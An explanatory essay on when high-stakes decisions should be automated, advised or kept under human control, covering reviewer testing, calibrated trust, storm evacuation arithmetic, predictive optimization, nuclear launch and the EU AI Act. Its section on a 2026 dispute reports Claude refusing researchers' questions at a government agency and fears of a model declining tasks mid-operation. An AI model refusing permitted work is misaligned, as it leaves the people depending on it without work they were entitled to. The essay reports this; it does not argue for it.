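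The organisation then needs to check overrides against what happened. If it assigns cases to reviewers at random, it can compare their results fairly, as in the bail study. This takes many overrides, because a reviewer who is right in 12 of 20 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. With 100 overrides, 60 of them right, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Reviewers with good records can keep wide discretion, while the others might be allowed to overrule the system only because of a fact that a colleague can verify.

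Planted cases help with rare disasters, which will never produce enough outcomes to score a reviewer's decisions. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage to see whether screeners notice them. An organisation can likewise add wrong recommendations to a reviewer's queue, along with difficult but correct ones, and intercept her answers before anyone acts on them. If she rejects 18 of 20 wrong recommendations, her record on those alone looks excellent, but if she also rejects 15 of 20 correct ones, she is rejecting most recommendations whether or not they are wrong.

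The organisation should also use measurements to set the time allowed for each case. It can give reviewers the same mix of planted cases with one, five and fifteen minutes for each, and find the point at which extra time stops improving their decisions. If reviewers don't have that much time for every case, the organisation can send them fewer cases. Reviewers also need to decide some cases without the system, so that they still know how to do the job when the system fails.

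## Deciding how much to trust an automated high-stakes decision

An organisation that has measured both its system and its reviewers still has to decide how far to rely on each. Researchers usually treat this as a question of calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its accuracy justifies. If a program reads 95% of clear scans correctly and 60% of blurred ones, a doctor with calibrated trust will usually follow it on the clear scans and look for more evidence on the blurred ones.

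### What calibrated trust assumes

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that calibrated trust suits small worlds and that researchers have extended it to large ones, where it does not fit. In the paper's example, a hiker reaches a fork in fog as a storm approaches, and an AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. She takes it, but it has no trees to shelter her from the rain, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She was right to trust the tool about distance, but her choice also depended on shelter and footing.

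Judging whether the hiker trusted the tool correctly requires knowing the right answer. We can know which path is shorter, but not which path will keep her from being hurt. The standard of success also has to stay the same, yet people often work out what they want while they are deciding, and an AI adviser can change what they want. Finally, someone must have settled the options and goals beforehand. A measure of the hiker's trust in the tool leaves out her other options, which were to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask a more experienced walker.

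Benk and Sokol therefore distinguish three levels of decision. The lowest is the choice itself, such as going left or right. The second is the strategy for choosing. The hiker could follow a rule she set in advance, flip a coin, delegate to someone else, or take a small reversible step and leave the larger question for later. The highest is the structure of the problem, meaning its goals, options and criteria. Trusting an AI system is a form of delegating, so a study of calibrated trust tests whether the system deserved to be trusted, but not whether delegating was a good strategy.

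Defenders of calibrated trust reply that the concept only needs a more exact definition. Guo and colleagues (2024), whom Benk and Sokol discuss, base theirs on statistical decision theory. They compare people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who knows the value of every outcome and updates her beliefs correctly. If she would be right in 85% of cases and real users with the same information are right in 75%, the ten-point gap measures their loss. Hullman and colleagues (2025) add that without such a benchmark, studies can describe people's decisions but can't rigorously show that they were bad. Benk and Sokol answer that the benchmark exists only after someone has settled what the problem is.

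Large-world decisions have no benchmark, so researchers should not claim that somebody trusted a system too much in making one, because the claim has no clear meaning. But most of these decisions contain small-world parts, such as calculating the length of a path, and a user can calibrate her trust in the system on those parts. Benk and Sokol have not tested whether people decide better when AI helps them at the higher levels.

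### Judging the process as well as the outcome

Even if nobody can say which choice was correct, a reviewer can ask whether the decision-makers understood their goals, considered suitable options and chose a sensible strategy. Benk and Sokol admit that judging decisions this way goes against a strong instinct, since most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's decision a success after her injury, however well she made it.

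Outcomes are still evidence, though a single outcome may be weak evidence. Suppose a careful team's decisions turn out badly 5% of the time and a careless team's 15%. One success hardly distinguishes them, because the careful team had a 95% chance of succeeding and the careless team had an 85% chance. Over 100 decisions, the careful team would have about 5 failures and the careless team about 15. An organisation can therefore judge frequent decisions mainly by their results, but has to judge a rare decision mainly by what people knew and did at the time.

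Teams may learn merely to produce good paperwork. *What is Legitimate Decision Support?* (2022) proposes a stricter test, in which providers of decision support must convince its users and actively search for as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. An inspector can apply this test by asking who was invited to object, what they objected to and what changed as a result. If nothing ever changed, the search was probably not serious.

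### Seven questions to ask in order

Lists of questions are an established way to examine a predictive tool before anyone builds it. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) turn ideas about valid measurement into questions about whether a prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it. The following list applies to a wider range of decisions.

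1. Is there an answer key? Someone must be able to find out whether past decisions were right, and there must be enough of them to measure an error rate.
2. Does the decision depend only on events inside the forecast horizon?
3. How would a shift in conditions show? If a bank makes 10,000 loans a month and bad loans take a year to default, it will have made 120,000 before it learns that its model has stopped working.
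4. Can an error be undone, and at what cost?
5. How long is there to decide, on the busiest day as well as on an average one?
6. Who can review the decision? The reviewer needs facts that the system lacks, the authority to overrule it and a measured record of doing so well.
7. Who answers for it? This should be a named person who can stop the system and explain its decisions to the people they affect.

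The first three questions establish whether anyone knows how accurate the system will be on this case. They come first because a poor answer to them affects the answers to the later questions. For example, a reviewer who has never learnt whether her overrides were right has no record to show for the sixth question.

Some decisions have no correct answer to check against, even for the person who lives with the result. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) discusses choices, such as a career, that may change what a person values. A system can estimate a student's chance of getting a job as a programmer, but not what that life will mean to her once it has changed her. Ji warns that such an estimate can make radical uncertainty look like ordinary uncertainty.

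The last question matters most in public decisions. Tretter (2025) warns in *Opportunities and challenges of AI-systems in political decision-making contexts* that politicians may come to present a system's proposal as having no alternative. Voters can remove a minister but not the system, so the minister has to be able to defend the choice without using the system's proposal as the justification.

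### Four arrangements

The answers lead to one of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automate | There is an answer key, conditions are familiar, shifts show quickly and errors are cheap to undo | Holding a suspicious card payment until the customer confirms it |
| Automate with abstention | As above, but some errors are serious, and people who do better on doubtful cases have time to take them | Reading routine X-rays |
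| Advise only | The answer key is incomplete or the case is unfamiliar, and a person with other information has time to consider it | Ordering an evacuation |
| Keep the model out | Nobody can check its output before an act that cannot be undone, or nobody will answer for the result | Launching nuclear weapons |

Advice can do harm even when a person is free to ignore it. In the film-question experiments, people who could consult an AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", although the AI was nearly always wrong. Showing a decision-maker a number that nobody can check may make her decision worse.

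A very short deadline can force a decision to be automated. When a car detects a pedestrian, there is no time to consult a person, so engineers have to decide beforehand when the car may brake by itself. This is acceptable because braking is usually safer than doing nothing and because engineers can test it many thousands of times. Other systems that must act this quickly also need testing, because a short deadline does not make them accurate.

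### A storm stronger than any on record

The numbers in this example are invented. A coastal town has to decide whether to evacuate before a storm. Evacuation costs 10, and being caught unprepared costs 500. If p is the chance that the storm will strike, staying has an expected cost of 500p, so the town should evacuate when

500p > 10, or p > 2%

The model's estimate of p is 1%. If that is right, staying has an expected cost of 5, and the town should not evacuate. But the storm is stronger than any on record, and AI weather models trained without strong cyclones have wrongly forecast that such storms would weaken. The town's forecasters consider any value from 0.5% to 8% defensible, so the expected cost of staying ranges from 2.5 to 40, and the better choice depends on where p falls in that range. The model's estimate cannot settle this because the forecasters doubt its accuracy for storms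 this strong.

The town also has a third option. For a cost of 2, it can move hospital patients inland and bring in buses, which would leave time for a full evacuation if a new forecast in 12 hours called for one. Suppose the new forecast will give a warning in 80% of cases where the storm is going to strike and in 10% of cases where it isn't, and that completing the evacuation costs another 10. The expected cost of this option is

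2 + p × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 500) + (1 − p) × 0.1 × 10 = 3 + 107p

| Option | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Evacuate now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First step, then decide | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 11.6 |

The first step has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.8% and 6.5%, which is most of the range. Outside that interval, its expected loss is at most 1.6 higher than the best option's, whereas staying could add 30 and evacuating at once could add 7.5. Minimax regret therefore favours the first step. Maxmin expected utility narrowly favours evacuating now, because the worst-case expected loss is 10 for evacuating and 11.6 for the first step. The mayor still has to choose between these rules, but her choice matters much less than before.

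The step is worth taking only if the new forecast brings new evidence. If the new forecast came from another run of the same doubtful model and missed half of the strikes, the cost would be 3 + 254p, and evacuating would be better than the first step unless p was below about 2.8%. The town should instead plan to use measurements that do not depend on the model, such as readings from aircraft and buoys.

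Judged by the questions, the model should only advise. Its forecast can be checked afterwards, because everyone will know whether the storm struck, but its error rate can't be measured, because there are no past storms of this strength. Residents will also need to judge the mayor by her process, because if she evacuates whenever the chance is just above 2%, about 49 in 50 of those evacuations will turn out to have been unnecessary. If each unnecessary evacuation makes people less willing to leave the next time, its true cost is higher than 10. At a cost of 15, the threshold would be 3%.

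### Predictions about individuals

Officials and companies use machine-learning predictions to decide whom to detain, hire, insure or investigate. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) call it "predictive optimization" when a system predicts a person's future and uses the prediction to make decisions about them. They found 47 examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, examined eight in detail, and describe seven flaws.

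| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A correct prediction can still lead to a bad decision | Higher bail, set because a defendant seems likely to reoffend, can make reoffending more likely |
| The system predicts a poor stand-in for the real goal | Optum's ImpactPro predicted healthcare costs in place of medical need |
| New cases differ from the training data | In some places that used one bail tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data |
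| People's futures are hard to predict | Epic claimed that its sepsis tool scored 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside study found 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing |
| The system works less well for some groups, and equalising the statistics may leave the inequality in place | Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool after critics reported racial bias in a similar one |
| People cannot contest the decision | A Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
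| People adapt to the score | A proposed way of allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect theirs |

A single flaw in the bail tool could do a lot of harm. If a score meant a 20% chance of violent reoffending in the training data, it might mean only about a 2% chance where such crimes are a tenth as common. A court that kept the old cut-off would detain many people who posed little danger.

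Developers claim their systems are accurate, fair and efficient. Upstart, a lending company, says its model is significantly more accurate than traditional ones and that about three-quarters of its loans are fully automated. The makers of Velogica, which assesses applicants for life insurance, say people examine fewer than 5% of applications. Wang and colleagues reply that the flaws undercut these claims. For instance, a proper appeals process needs staff, which reduces the savings from automation. They conclude that people should treat any such system as illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids the flaws.

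The burden of proof can reasonably fall on developers, since they have the data. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024, published version) argues that such systems fail "on their own terms", so developers can answer with evidence. But the paper does not show how common serious flaws are across all such systems. Kapoor and Narayanan explain in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the researchers picked the eight most consequential applications and chose criticisms that challenged the developers' claims. The paper also does not show that people would decide better. Judges' predictions about defendants are subject to most of the same flaws, and the judges in the bail study mostly did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it.

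For many of these decisions, the best arrangement depends on how the prediction is used. A college that uses a dropout score to offer students extra tutoring can automate the offers, because a student who doesn't need the help can turn it down. If the college used the same score to reject applicants, it would never learn how they would have done, and the harm from a mistaken rejection would be much harder to undo.

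### Keeping nuclear launch under human control

The US government promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

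Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made the opposing argument in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), where they warned that faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president too few minutes to respond. They suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct a response chosen in advance. An enemy who knew that retaliation was certain would have less reason to strike first.

The answers to nearly every other question count against automation. Nobody has a set of real nuclear attacks on which to test the system, an adversary can change its methods, and a launch cannot be undone. Even 40 years without a false alarm would, by the rule of three, show only that the rate was below about 7.5% a year. The actual record is worse, because American computers wrongly reported Soviet attacks in 1979 and 1980, before the Soviet false alarm that Petrov dismissed. Governments can also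 gain time in other ways, such as by keeping submarines that would survive a first strike, so that they do not have to launch before they are sure that an attack is real.

A promise of human control means little if a president has six minutes to decide and sees only a machine's conclusion. The American commitment is stronger than the one Biden and Xi made because it also covers the information that reaches the president. Officers need to see the evidence behind an alarm and check it against an independent source, as Petrov did with ground radar.

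### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 a company and a government disagreed about whether a language model could be trusted with lethal decisions and who had the right to judge that. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI services within 180 days. Secretary Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and officials to remove testing and certification policies that slowed this down.

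Anthropic, whose Claude models the Department of War was already using, refused to give up two exceptions to lawful use: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. Its chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the department makes military decisions, called partly autonomous weapons vital and thought fully autonomous ones might become so. But he wrote that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, that without proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgement that trained troops do, and that the necessary safeguards did not exist. He added that the department had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability.

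The government's case was mainly about authority. The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records the department's position that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. The America First Policy Institute argued in court in support of the government. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* explains the argument that decisions about war should rest with officials who are accountable to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter an essential technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

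An elected government has a much better claim than a company to answer for how it fights a war, but that does not make a model reliable. Neither Hegseth's memorandum nor Amodei's statement gives an error rate for choosing targets. Amodei's warning deserves some weight because his company knows its model well and risked losing a large customer, but it is not a test result. Hegseth may be right that delay does more harm than errors, but he did not estimate the harm from either.

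The 30-day limit makes the missing evidence harder to collect. By the rule of three, showing that a new model makes fewer than one serious error in 10,000 decisions takes 30,000 independent trials with no serious errors, or 1,000 a day for 30 days. Simulations could provide that many trials, but only of situations that somebody had thought to simulate. The test would also have to start again with each new model.

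The department's fear of a refusal is reasonable too. A model that declines a task mid-operation abstains when nobody is ready to take over, much like the cars that waited at dark junctions in San Francisco. The department can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance what the model will not do, testing it on those boundaries and keeping another system available. It can also choose a different supplier, as Amodei acknowledged.

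On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court called the record justifying these actions "slim". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in August the court found that the designation was invalid under one statute and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements.

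In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this statute as applying even if the supplier has no hostile motive. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. The majority found it reasonable to fear that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

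The courts were deciding what the government may do to a supplier, not whether a language model can safely choose targets. Its safety probably depends on the weapon. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles has seconds to act, a narrow task and few civilians nearby, so people can set its limits and let it run. A weapon that picks out fighters in a city faces opponents who disguise themselves, and nobody may ever establish who some of the dead were. Without adequate records of who was actually a fighter, its designers cannot show that it is accurate enough to act alone.

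### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse a decision, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and life insurance pricing, so the act covers much of what Wang and colleagues criticise. It does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

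These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

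The EU's data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then she can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision, so a company could comply by using a system that refers only doubtful cases to a person. But it also does not require anyone to show that the overseers improve the decisions, which Green wants agencies to do.

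### When keeping people in charge does harm

Keeping a person in charge can also harm people, even when it seems like the cautious choice. Suppose a hospital's doctors read 100,000 scans a year and miss 90 cancers, while a program tested on that hospital's scans misses 60. Each year that the hospital keeps using only the doctors, it misses 30 more cancers than it would with the program.

The hospital may worry that a new scanner will make the program fail badly, so that it misses 400 a year. If the chance of this happening is x, the program's expected number of misses is

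60 × (1 − x) + 400 × x = 60 + 340x

This is higher than the doctors' 90 only if x is above 8.8%. If monthly checks would reveal the failure, it would last about a month and add around 28 misses. The program would then still do slightly better than the doctors, even if it were certain to fail once that year. For frequent decisions that can be checked against known answers, detecting a failure quickly can therefore matter more than ruling it out. No such calculation is possible for nuclear launch, because there may be no chance to correct the system after its first failure.

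The same reasoning applies to fairness. A judge who overrules an accurate risk score may detain someone who would have caused no trouble, and that person is no more likely to discover the judge's mistake than a computer's. Anyone who rejects a system because it is biased should measure the bias of the people who would replace it.

A program can miss fewer cancers in total and still do harm to one group. Suppose that, among women with dense breast tissue, the program misses 40 cancers and the doctors miss 15, while among all other patients it misses 20 and they miss 75. The program is better overall but much worse for the first group. If the doctors read the scans of women with dense tissue and the program reads the rest, together they will miss 15 + 20 = 35 cancers, fewer than either would miss alone.
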